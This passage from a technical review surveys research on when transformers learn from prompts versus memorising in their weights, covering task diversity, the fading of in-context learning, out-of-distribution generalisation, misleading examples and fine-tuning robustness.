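Here r is a character's rank by frequency. With s = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. At this setting, the model memorised the labels of the ten most common characters but never those of the rare ones, and it could still learn new labels from the prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with s close to 1. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reproduces the split between memorisation and in-context learning in a simple theoretical model. Rare classes lead to in-context learning at first, but in-weight learning can replace it as examples of a class accumulate.

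Architecture matters too. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance on the in-context test. This may be specific to the Omniglot task, because the LSTMs that Xie and colleagues trained on a different artificial dataset did learn from their prompts.

A long tail of rare tasks also has a drawback. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) prove bounds on the error of in-context learning and test their predictions on numerical tasks. They find that heavier tails help a model identify the right task under distribution shift, but make it generalise less well when training data are limited.

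### The number of training tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many tasks a transformer must be pretrained on before it can learn new ones from a prompt. Each task was a linear rule with eight slopes, and a prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples of one rule. The paper compares the transformer with two ideal predictors. One, the memorising predictor, has the exact list of pretraining tasks and uses the examples only to work out which one applies. The other, the generalising predictor, is ridge regression, which can estimate any slopes.

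A rule with a single slope shows the difference. Suppose the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and the only slopes in pretraining were 1 and 4. The memorising predictor weights each slope by exp(−E / 2σ²), where E is the slope's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the study. The errors are 5 for slope 1 and 20 for slope 4, which gives weights of e^(−10) and e^(−40). The predictor is therefore practically certain of slope 1 and answers 3. Ridge regression estimates the slope as

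Σ x_i y_i / (Σ x_i² + σ²) = 10 / 5.25 = 1.90

and answers 5.7, close to the correct 6. Further examples of the same rule would bring ridge regression closer still, while the memorising predictor would continue to answer 3.

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model more specialised in those tasks. Above the threshold, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor would have achieved a lower training loss.

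The threshold rose to about 65,000 tasks when each rule had 32 slopes, and fell with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The new tasks came from the same broad distribution as the pretraining tasks, so the result does not show that the model could handle rules outside it.

These findings limit the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because the transformer learned tasks that a prior containing only the pretraining tasks would rule out.

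### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues trained their models for 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments, most of them for 50 million steps. Every training sequence included labelled drawings of the character the model had to identify, so copying the label from the prompt would always have worked. In-context learning still peaked and then declined, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who monitored only the loss would not have noticed the change.

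The researchers suggest that in-context learning fades partly because the softmax in attention gives every token some weight. Copying a label from the context is therefore never perfectly precise, and a memorised label can reduce the training loss a little further. They also found signs that the two strategies compete for the network's capacity. Wider models lost in-context learning more slowly. Weight decay in the feedforward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, also slowed the decline, but weight decay in the attention layers alone did not.

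Increasing the number of characters delayed the decline, as did a Zipf distribution with s = 1. With s = 2, in-context learning never appeared. Weight decay across the whole network seemed to prevent the decline for as long as the experiments ran, but those models did little or no in-weights learning.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer transformer to find out what replaces in-context learning. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy: it had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use that knowledge only when the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even if it was next to the wrong drawing. Otherwise, its accuracy was barely above chance.

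The change was mainly in the first layer. Early in training, its heads attended to the previous token, which supplied the information that the second layer's induction heads need. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own token. The second layer hardly changed, so the two strategies share this component. In this set-up, in-context learning could not appear quickly on its own, and emerged only because the slower hybrid was developing at the same time. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained exactly the same drawing as the query, consistent with the suggestion that imprecise matching drives the decline.

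### Stable tasks and reliable prompts

In these experiments the labels were mostly fixed and the prompts were accurate. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied both conditions in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*. "Environmental stability" is how far the correct answers stay the same from one training step to the next. "Cue reliability" is how accurately the examples in a prompt show the current answers.

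The ideas come from evolutionary biology. Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* grow a protective helmet and tail spine when they detect chemicals from predators, while genetically identical animals in safer water do not. Biologists call this phenotypic plasticity. (In machine learning, "plasticity" usually means a network's ability to keep learning with further training.) The genes correspond to a model's weights, and the chemical signal corresponds to the prompt. Theory predicts that evolution favours phenotypic plasticity when conditions change and reliable signals are available.

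Under stable conditions, a flexible response can become fixed. The biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which caused some to develop wings without the usual cross-veins. He repeatedly bred from those flies until their descendants developed such wings without the heat. Ku and colleagues compare this process, called genetic assimilation, to in-weights learning replacing in-context learning.

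Their sinusoid task asks the model to predict a point on a wave from ten other points. The wave at training step t is

f_t(x) = A_t sin(x + φ_t)

where A_t is its height and φ_t its horizontal shift. To make the prompt less reliable, the researchers added random noise to the ten points, with a variance between 0 and 1.5. They controlled stability with a number α between 0 and 1:

θ_t = α θ_(t−1) + (1 − α) θ̃_t

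Here θ_t is the pair (A_t, φ_t), and θ̃_t is a newly drawn random pair. Every training step has a new wave when α = 0, and the wave never changes when α = 1.

In the Omniglot task, each of the 1,623 characters has a label of 0 or 1. At every training step, a label stays the same with probability γ and otherwise flips. Stability is α = 2γ − 1, so labels are permanent at α = 1 and completely unpredictable from step to step at α = 0. The prompt contains two labelled drawings, one showing the same character as the query. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, which ranges from 0.5, where the label gives no information, to 1.

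Ku and colleagues trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps under 273 combinations of settings. To see which strategy a model preferred, they gave it prompts based on an unrelated task, so that the prompt and the current training task implied different answers. They then calculated a preference score:

S = E_weights / (E_prompt + E_weights)

E_prompt is the model's error measured against the prompt's answer, and E_weights is its error measured against the training task's answer. Errors of 0.1 and 0.9 give S = 0.9, a strong preference for the prompt. A score near 0 means the model ignores the prompt. The score measures only preference, so a model that is equally wrong by both standards scores 0.5.

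By the end of training, the models had stored stable tasks in their weights. In both settings, S fell steeply as α approached 1. When the task changed quickly and the prompts were reliable, the models relied on the prompt. The paper's subheading "Stable environments favor ICL" (in-context learning) is evidently a mistake, since the abstract, the paragraph below it and the results all support the opposite conclusion.

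In the Omniglot task, the reliability of the prompt was the main influence whenever α was below 0.95. The speed at which labels change helps explain this. At α = 0.95, a label flips every 40 steps on average. With 128 sequences per step, a given character is the query only about three times in that period, which leaves little opportunity to store its current label in the weights.

The sinusoid results are harder to interpret because the formula for θ_t also makes the waves more alike as α rises. For α below 1, the long-run variance of the wave's height is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times the variance of the fresh draws, or one ninth of it at α = 0.8. A model can then do fairly well by memorising the average wave, even if successive waves are only weakly related. The Omniglot labels stay evenly divided between 0 and 1 at every α, so they provide clearer evidence about stability.

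### Which strategy comes first

With permanent Omniglot labels, the models first relied on the prompt and later came to rely more on their weights. The order was reversed in the sinusoid task at α = 0.8, where they started by relying on their weights and began to use the prompt later, especially when the prompt was reliable.

Ku and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. In the Omniglot task, a model only has to match two drawings and copy a label to use the prompt, whereas in-weights learning means memorising 1,623 labels. In the sinusoid task, the model only has to store one typical wave in its weights, but to use the prompt it must fit a curve during its forward pass.

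They measured the cost as the total loss that accumulates during training:

cost = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x_t, θ_(t−1))

In this formula, θ_(t−1) is the model's weights before it trains on example t. A strategy that the model learns quickly has a low total loss, because the loss is high only briefly. The researchers trained models on each strategy in conditions that strongly favoured it. For in-weights learning, for example, the labels were fixed and the prompts were useless. In-context learning had the lower total loss in the Omniglot task, and in-weights learning had the lower total loss in the sinusoid task. In both tasks, models had started with the strategy that had the lower total loss.

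They then directly reduced the training needed to memorize the Omniglot characters by cutting their number from 1,623 to 100. Seeing each of N equally common characters at least once takes roughly N ln N random draws, or about 12,000 for 1,623 characters and 460 for 100. With 100 characters, α = 0.999 and ρ = 0.95, the models first relied on their weights and later switched to the prompt. This is good evidence that the amount of training each strategy needs determines which one comes first.

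Cost explains the later switch to the prompt less well. The switch may be partly due to Ku and colleagues gradually lowering the learning rate, as is common practice. Smaller updates make it harder for the weights to follow labels that are still changing.

In one important exception to the effect of stability, when Omniglot prompts were always correct (ρ = 1), the models still strongly preferred the prompt at the end of training, even with permanent labels. Biological theory predicts otherwise, because staying flexible is a continuing burden on an organism. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning places a negligible burden on transformers, or that the labels are too hard to memorise. When both strategies work, the model may keep the one it learned more easily.

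The exception might also disappear with longer training. The 2023 experiments on fading also used permanent labels and accurate prompts, and in-context learning had not yet peaked after 500,000 steps, ten times as many as Ku and colleagues used.

The biological parallel has other limits. The sinusoid models shifted from relying on their weights to relying on the prompt, which is the reverse of genetic assimilation. The hybrid strategy that replaced in-context learning in the 2025 experiments still needed the right label in the prompt, whereas Waddington's flies eventually needed no heat. Ku and colleagues claim only that the two systems respond similarly to predictable conditions, not that training works like genetic inheritance.

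### Accuracy against simplicity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the task threshold and the fading of in-context learning with a single formula. They treat a transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising predictor, like the two in the regression example. In simplified notation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

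log-odds = c N^(1−a) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the pretraining tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants a and c describe how quickly training evidence accumulates. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so ΔK grows with the number of tasks.

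Early in training, N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the model favours the simpler, generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's lower loss counts for more, and eventually the model favours that predictor instead. For example, with a = 0.5, c = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10, the two terms are equal when √N = 100, or after 10,000 steps. If a greater variety of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL, they are equal when √N = 400, or after 160,000 steps. A moderate increase in variety can therefore make in-context learning last much longer.

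Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory on linear regression, classification and estimating the mixture of balls in an urn. They fitted only three constants in each setting, and the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression (1 is a perfect fit). They tested only sequences from the pretraining tasks and had to specify the two competing predictors in advance.

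Raventós and colleagues found that models above the task threshold kept approaching ridge regression, even after 2 million steps. This conflicts with the account of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which a model trained on many tasks still drifts towards memorisation, but very slowly. They accept that the drift could take practically forever once the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a possible resolution. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it, and found two thresholds in the number of chains:

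- Below the lower threshold, the network memorises the chains before it can develop the general solution.
- Between the thresholds, the general solution forms first, but memorisation eventually replaces it.
- Above the upper threshold, the network apparently cannot store the chains reliably and continues to generalise.

The lower threshold results from a race between two circuits, and the upper one from the network's limited capacity. Between the thresholds, the general solution lasts longer as the number of chains approaches the upper one, about four times as long each time the remaining distance halves. On this account, whether in-context learning fades depends on how much the network can store as well as on how long training continues. The upper threshold is still a hypothesis based on this trend and on a simplified model of the memorising circuit.

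*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) finds competition in an even simpler transformer, which has two layers with one attention head each. Training changed the weights mainly along four directions, three of which supported in-context learning and one in-weights learning. Only in-context learning worked for the rare part of the data.

Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt may also teach a model to copy labels carelessly. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models copied labels from the prompt more when all the examples in the training prompts resembled the target. When the examples were chosen at random, copying declined during training. Accurate and relevant examples may therefore not be enough to teach a model to use its prompt well if copying the nearest label usually works.

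### From small models to large language models

Artificial tasks let researchers change one property of the data at a time, which would be very expensive with a large language model. They can also disprove general claims. One clear case of in-context learning fading while the loss keeps falling is enough to show that it does not always persist.

The specific numbers do not carry over to models trained on large bodies of text, because nobody has an agreed way to divide such text into tasks and count them, as Raventós and colleagues could do exactly with their regression tasks. The definition of in-context learning is also narrower in these experiments than in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which includes much broader abilities, such as learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt. The results for matching characters may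 not apply to those abilities.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feedforward layers made memorisation more likely, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small model raised the number of tasks it needed. But in the 2023 experiments on fading, models with wider token vectors kept their in-context learning for longer. These studies changed different parts of the network and give no consistent basis for predicting how a model thousands of times larger would behave.

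It is therefore an open question whether in-context learning fades in large language models. The researchers who discovered fading did not test any large language models. They suggested that the many rare words in natural language might explain why nobody had reported fading in these models by 2023. Shen and colleagues observed that the ability was stable in GPT-J, which is some evidence against rapid fading but little evidence about what happens with much longer training. A developer could test for fading directly by saving copies of a model throughout pretraining and giving each one the same examples with arbitrary new labels.

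## How well learning from the prompt holds up on unfamiliar tasks

A prompt may contain new examples of a task the model was trained on, a new task from a family that pretraining covered, or a task from outside that family. Suppose a small model was pretrained on a thousand rules of the form y = wx, with slopes w between 1 and 4. New values of x with one of those slopes are new examples of a known task. A slope of 2.37, if it was not among the thousand, is a new task from the trained family. A slope of −3 is outside the range, and y = x² is outside the family altogether.

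The experiments by Raventós and colleagues on the number of pretraining tasks tested models on new tasks from the family they were trained on. Since 2025, several groups have studied tasks outside the training family, mostly with small transformers, because researchers know exactly which tasks those models have seen.

### Training on part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) pretrains transformers on one region of a space of tasks and tests them on the rest. Each task is a linear rule with ten slopes:

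y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_10 x_10 + noise

The ten slopes form a vector w, which always has length 1, so each task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Tasks at neighbouring points have similar slopes, and tasks at opposite points have the same slopes with reversed signs.

The training tasks came from a cap of the sphere, which contains every point within an angle φ of a fixed pole. A φ of 90° gives half the sphere, and 180° gives all of it. The researchers trained 12 models, with φ rising from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They gave each model prompts of 50 examples and measured its error on tasks from each 5°-wide band of the sphere, from the pole to the opposite side.

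When φ was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside their cap and badly outside it, although those trained on caps of 45° or more had some success beyond the edge. When φ was above about 120°, the error was low and almost the same at every angle, so a model could learn a task nearly opposite the pole without having trained on anything close to it. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

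The threshold stayed near 120° in models with two, three and ten layers, and when the rules had only three slopes. It was about 135° for a classification task. For a small nonlinear network with 12 parameters, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the parameters. Models trained on caps of at least 45° also handled slope vectors shorter than 1, which were not in their training data.

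In ten dimensions, a cap with a half-angle of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so success "over the whole sphere" requires generalizing to only a small unfamiliar part. But the threshold was at nearly the same angle in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75%, so coverage alone cannot explain it. Goddard and colleagues do not have a theory that predicts the angle.

### Why exact Bayesian inference fails outside the cap

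The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training tasks estimates the slopes by averaging over all the tasks it considers possible:

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) L(w) dw / ∫ p(w) L(w) dw

Here p(w) is the prior probability density of a task, and L(w) is the likelihood of the prompt's examples under that task. Outside the cap, p(w) is zero, so those tasks contribute nothing to the average, however well they fit the examples. The best the predictor can do is to settle on the most suitable task inside the cap. (Goddard and colleagues place the average on the cap itself. Strictly, an average of points on a curved surface can lie beneath it, but it still cannot pass the flat plane through the cap's edge.)

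If two slope vectors of length 1 are at an angle a to each other, using one in place of the other gives an expected squared error of 2 − 2 cos a. Suppose the cap ends at 120° and the new task is at 175°. The nearest permitted task is 55° away, so using it gives an error of 2 − 2 cos 55° = 0.85. Always answering zero would give an error of 1, so 50 good examples reduce the error by only 15%.

The trained transformers did much better than this because they had not learned the ideal Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. Pretraining measures errors only inside the cap, where quite different methods can give nearly the same answers. Ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting slopes without using a prior, can recover ten slopes exactly from ten noiseless examples, so knowing where the cap ends is of little further help with prompts of up to 50 examples. Above the threshold, the transformers'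 errors were close to those of least squares, which works equally well all over the sphere.

### The cost of generality

A prior is most useful when examples are scarce. A predictor specialised for a 15° cap can guess the slopes at the pole before seeing any examples, with an expected squared error of at most 2 − 2 cos 15° ≈ 0.07. Least squares starts with an error of 1. If it chooses the shortest slope vector that fits k noiseless examples, its expected error is 1 − k/10, which is still 0.5 after five examples. It catches up only with the tenth example.

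Goddard and colleagues observed this trade-off in their transformers. On short prompts, models trained on narrow caps were more accurate than least squares for tasks within those caps, while the general models performed much like least squares. After ten examples, least squares had no error, but the general models still had a small one. On long prompts, the model trained on the 15° cap was less accurate than least squares, even on tasks from its own cap.

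A developer who knows which tasks users will bring and expects short prompts may therefore prefer a specialised model, but it would be a poor choice if the tasks might change.

### Number of tasks and variety of tasks

The angle of the cap measures how different the training tasks are from one another, which is separate from how many there are. Goddard and colleagues varied both in 480 further models, using between 4 and 2,048 tasks and all 12 angles. They counted generalisation as good if the error was below 0.01 after scaling, and found three regimes:

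| Pretraining tasks | Known tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few for the size of the cap | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Good | Good | Poor |
| Many, from a wide cap | Good | Good | Good |

In the first regime, the model has only memorised its training tasks, which the researchers call in-weights learning. Wide caps need more tasks than narrow ones, apparently because the same number of tasks is spread more thinly over a larger area. The exact boundaries depend on the chosen cut-off of 0.01.

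Testing a model on tasks held out at random from the training collection measures performance only inside the cap. Models in the second regime (the middle row) and the third would both pass such a test, but only those in the third can handle tasks outside the cap.

### Missing directions and unfamiliar combinations

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove when a simple transformer can handle tasks that had zero probability in pretraining. Suppose a rule has two slopes, w_1 and w_2, but w_2 = 0 in every pretraining task, so only w_1 varies. The trained model estimates w_1 from the prompt and ignores any sign of w_2, which could only have been noise in pretraining. If a new task depends on both slopes, the model misses the effect of w_2, however many examples the prompt contains.

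In general, the training tasks vary in r directions, and the new tasks lie at an angle θ to them. As the prompt grows without limit, the error approaches

r sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With r = 5 and no noise, an angle of 30° leaves an error of 1.25 and an angle of 90° leaves an error of 5, the same as always answering zero.

The outcome changes if pretraining includes tasks of both kinds, some that vary only in w_1 and others that vary only in w_2. The model then keeps both parts of its estimate, so it can learn a task that combines them, although it has never seen a combination. The prompt must be long enough. For K separate sets of directions, the error is guaranteed to be less than δ above the noise if the prompts in both training and use contain more than

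(K(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1)

examples. With K = 2, r = 5, no noise and δ = 0.5, this means more than 99 examples. With K = 4, it means more than 189, so greater breadth again has a cost in prompt length. The proof covers a single layer of linear attention, but a small GPT-2 model with six layers showed the same pattern in experiments. So did a GPT-2 model trained on three cosine curves separately and tested on blends of them.

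Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion about blends in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on mixtures of function families. One mixture contained linear rules with 20 non-zero slopes and linear rules with two. The model trained on this mixture identified the family from the examples in the prompt and was almost as accurate as a model trained on that family alone. Models trained on only one of the two families did poorly on the other.

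The researchers then trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, and tested it on weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one component dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially. The model also stayed accurate on sine waves with moderately rare frequencies, but failed on extreme frequencies that were practically absent from training. The training frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than one in ten million fell below 0.01 or above 5.

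The two results on blends are probably compatible. Kwon and colleagues used three cosines with fixed frequencies, so the same method, estimating three coefficients, works for each curve and any blend of them. Yadlowsky and colleagues used a wave whose frequency was unknown. To fit a blend, a model would have to estimate a slope and a frequency together, which neither of the two trained families requires.

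Kwon and colleagues suggest that models may appear to succeed on unfamiliar tasks because those tasks are combinations of directions covered in pretraining. The sphere experiments show that being such a combination is not always enough. Even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions, so every task on the sphere is a combination of tasks inside the cap, but the models trained on narrow caps still failed outside them.

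The inputs can also shift while the rules stay familiar. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer linear attention tolerated new rules but not new kinds of input, which fits the fixed step-size failure described above. Goddard and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety in the training inputs causes such failures. When they tested this, they found a noisy transition towards better performance as the variety increased.

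### Choosing the mix of pretraining tasks

More variety in pretraining does not always help. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive a formula for the error of a simplified linear transformer when both the pretraining tasks and the test tasks can vary more in some directions than in others. If the two sets of tasks share the same main directions, the formula has the form

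error = S + (1/d) Σ_i λ_i p_i

where d is the number of directions and λ_i is how much the test tasks vary in direction i. The penalty p_i is small for directions that varied a lot in pretraining and large for those that varied little. S does not depend on how the test tasks' variation is divided among the directions.

Suppose two directions have penalties of 0.1 and 0.8. Test tasks with variations of 1.8 and 0.2 along those directions match the pretraining tasks well, and the second term is (0.18 + 0.16)/2 = 0.17. Swapping the variations raises it to (0.02 + 1.44)/2 = 0.73.

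The second term also predicted errors in a two-layer transformer with softmax attention. The rank correlation was 0.99, where 1 means the prediction puts all the test distributions in the right order of difficulty. A much simpler measure, which compares the two sets of tasks without accounting for limited training data, reached 0.96. These tests used rules with only 20 slopes, and all the test distributions shared their main directions with the pretraining tasks.

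The formula has two surprising consequences. First, when the pretraining and test tasks match badly, adding more distinct pretraining tasks can increase the error, because the model becomes better adapted to the wrong distribution. Second, when only a few distinct pretraining tasks are available, concentrating them in the most important directions can give a lower error than copying the test distribution. This advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and concentrating the tasks too much leaves too many directions uncovered.

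Azizian and Hasan analyse a related choice, how often pretraining should include extreme tasks. Suppose each task has a single parameter. Under a normal distribution with a variance of 1, a value of 10 is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times rarer than a value of 5. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it is only about 14 times rarer. A model trained on the heavy-tailed distribution therefore has a much weaker prior against unusual tasks, so a few examples can overcome it. However, a limited training set represents extreme tasks unreliably because it contains only a handful of them. This creates the trade-off, mentioned earlier, between robustness to shift and generalisation from limited data. In one of their settings, the model has to infer the average around which a quantity fluctuates and how quickly the quantity returns to it.

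### Changed labels in language models

Nobody can precisely define the range of tasks a large language model learned in pretraining, so researchers test such models with examples that contradict what pretraining taught. In a task on film reviews, for instance, the prompt might label every favourable review "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive".

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) applies this test to eight classification tasks. With eight correctly labelled examples, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rose from 69.5% to 79.3%. With eight flipped examples, it fell to 52.8%. These disrupted the model's usual answers but did not teach it to reverse them consistently. The study concludes that small models cannot replace the ordinary meaning of a label with a new one.

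*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) appears to contradict this. It also covers state-space models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size internal state, and hybrids that combine this with attention. On tasks that required understanding a text, such as identifying hate speech, all the models learned flipped labels from the prompt. Models based on self-attention gained the most from additional examples.

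Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies score answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* scores them against the flipped labels and tests whether examples improve the result. In a two-label task, a fall in ordinary accuracy from 69.5% to 52.8% is the same as a rise in accuracy on the flipped task from 30.5% to 47.2%. The examples help, but accuracy remains below the 50% expected from guessing, so a model can learn something from flipped labels without learning the new rule.

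### Misleading examples

The examples in a prompt may also contradict one another. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports tests in which a single example follows a different rule from the rest. The models performed the tasks reliably when all the examples were correct, but one corrupted example lowered their accuracy, whatever their size or architecture. Many of the wrong answers followed the corrupted example's rule.

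One bad example among eight would barely change an ideal Bayesian learner's conclusion. In the earlier case of "double the number" and "add one", each example that fits only one of the rules multiplies the odds in that rule's favour by 90. If seven examples support doubling and one supports adding one, the odds in favour of doubling rise by a factor of 90⁶, or about 500 billion. Language models evidently give minority examples far more influence than this, which counts against treating them as accurate Bayesian learners.

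When all the examples in a prompt agree on a false rule, a model can follow either the examples or its own knowledge. *When Context Misleads* (2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. Among the base versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, larger models were better at ordinary in-context learning but less resistant to misleading examples. The researchers removed different parts of the input and found that the examples caused most of the effect. They also describe Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as severely susceptible, and report a score as low as 13.56% among frontier models.

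A model that adopts new labels readily will do well on a flipped-label test and badly on FakeContext-Bench, but neither adopting nor resisting new labels is right in every case. If a shoe shop changes its returns policy, examples of its recent decisions should override what the model learned in pretraining, but a list of invented decisions pasted in by a customer should not. The two lists may look identical, so the model needs other information to tell them apart, such as who supplied them.

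Correct examples can mislead too. *From Harm to Help* (2025) finds that a worked solution can do harm to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, when the solution's wording resembles the new question. In one case, both problems involved the digits 1 to 8. The worked solution split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18 to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The new question was about divisibility by 22, and the model stated without justification that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each added up to 18.

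This case is a weaker illustration than it first appears. If the number uses each digit exactly once, divisibility by 11 does force both sums to be 18, so the copied result was correct. The model's reasoning was still faulty because it did not derive the sums from the divisibility rule and overlooked that the last digit had to be even. The study also found the opposite problem, where the model failed to apply a useful idea from a worked solution to a question that looked different.

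### Which failures more examples repair

Additional examples help when the prompt contains too little information. Ma and colleagues give a rule that language models are unlikely to have seen: multiply the position of a word's first letter in the alphabet by the number of letters in the word, then add one. "Cat" becomes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. That example also fits the rule "square the number of letters and add one", but a second example, "Dog" = 13, would rule out this alternative. Language models typically needed more than two examples to answer correctly, whereas two were enough for the easier task of matching academic subfields to their fields.

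Random errors in the answers also tend to average out. For least squares with ten slopes and a noise variance of 0.25, the expected error beyond the noise itself is 2.5/(n − 11), where n is the number of examples. It falls from 0.28 with 20 examples to 0.06 with 50 and 0.01 with 200. A transformer that has learned a similar method should benefit in the same way. But in the language models tested with one corrupted example, the loss of accuracy persisted across different numbers of examples.

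More examples in the prompt do not help when the model's learning method is unsuitable for them. In the analysis by Kwon and colleagues, a model that discards a direction discards it from every example. A Bayesian predictor whose prior is zero outside the cap has the same problem. The remedy in both cases is broader pretraining or a change to the model itself.

If the examples in a prompt are consistently wrong, adding more like them strengthens the evidence for the false rule. The remedy is to remove them or to include evidence that they are unreliable. Worked solutions that resemble the question only on the surface also need replacing, preferably with ones that share its underlying structure.

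The tests with real language models do not cover very long prompts. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* used at most eight examples and 2,048 tokens, while some current models accept a million tokens. Its results do not show whether hundreds of flipped examples would eventually teach a model the new labels, or whether the model would lose track of them in so much text.

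## Fine-tuning and accuracy on shifted data

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples, which changes its weights. A shoe shop could fine-tune a model on 5,000 past refund decisions, and the model would then need no examples in its prompt. But if all the decisions concern long emails, fine-tuning may raise accuracy on emails and lower it on the six-word messages customers send from their phones. Researchers have measured this trade-off mainly in image classification, where it is large and still appears in current tests. In some other tasks, fine-tuning has improved accuracy on shifted data too.

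### Which weights to train

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the pretrained model. It can fit the new task closely, but each task then needs its own complete copy of the model.

Last-layer training, or linear probing, updates only the model's final layer, the head. The earlier layers convert an input into a list of numbers, called its features, and the head combines them into an answer. Because the earlier layers stay frozen, this method works well only if pretraining has already produced features useful for the task.

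Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replaced a layer's usual calculation, h = W₀x, with

h = W₀x + (α/r) B A x

W₀ is a pretrained d × k matrix, B is d × r, A is r × k, and the constant α scales the added term BA. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. BA has the same shape as W₀, but its effect on an input x depends only on the r numbers in Ax. The method assumes that adapting to a new task requires only this kind of simple change.

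Full fine-tuning changes all d × k numbers in the matrix, while LoRA trains only r(d + k). In GPT-3, the query and value matrices each have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. With r = 4, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers for each matrix instead of 151 million. For both matrices in all 96 layers, the total is 18.9 million, about 0.01% of the model's 175 billion weights. The file for each customised version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can add the scaled product to W₀, so the customised model runs as fast as the original. On standard language benchmarks, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

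### Effective robustness

A model that improves on ordinary data usually improves on shifted data too. To separate robustness from this general improvement, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared each model's accuracy on shifted data with the level that its ordinary accuracy predicts. The difference is its effective robustness:

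ρ = acc_shift − β(acc_ordinary)

The function β comes from a set of standard models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives its usual form, a straight line on the logit scale:

logit β(a) = s × logit(a) + c, where logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The constants s and c set the line's slope and height. The ordinary data are usually photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 categories. ImageNetV2, one of the shifted datasets, was collected by following the original process as closely as possible. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, so a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 63% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

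High effective robustness doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a weak model can do better than expected on shifted data and still score low. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a new method produces. A useful method should improve both measures.

### CLIP and broad pretraining

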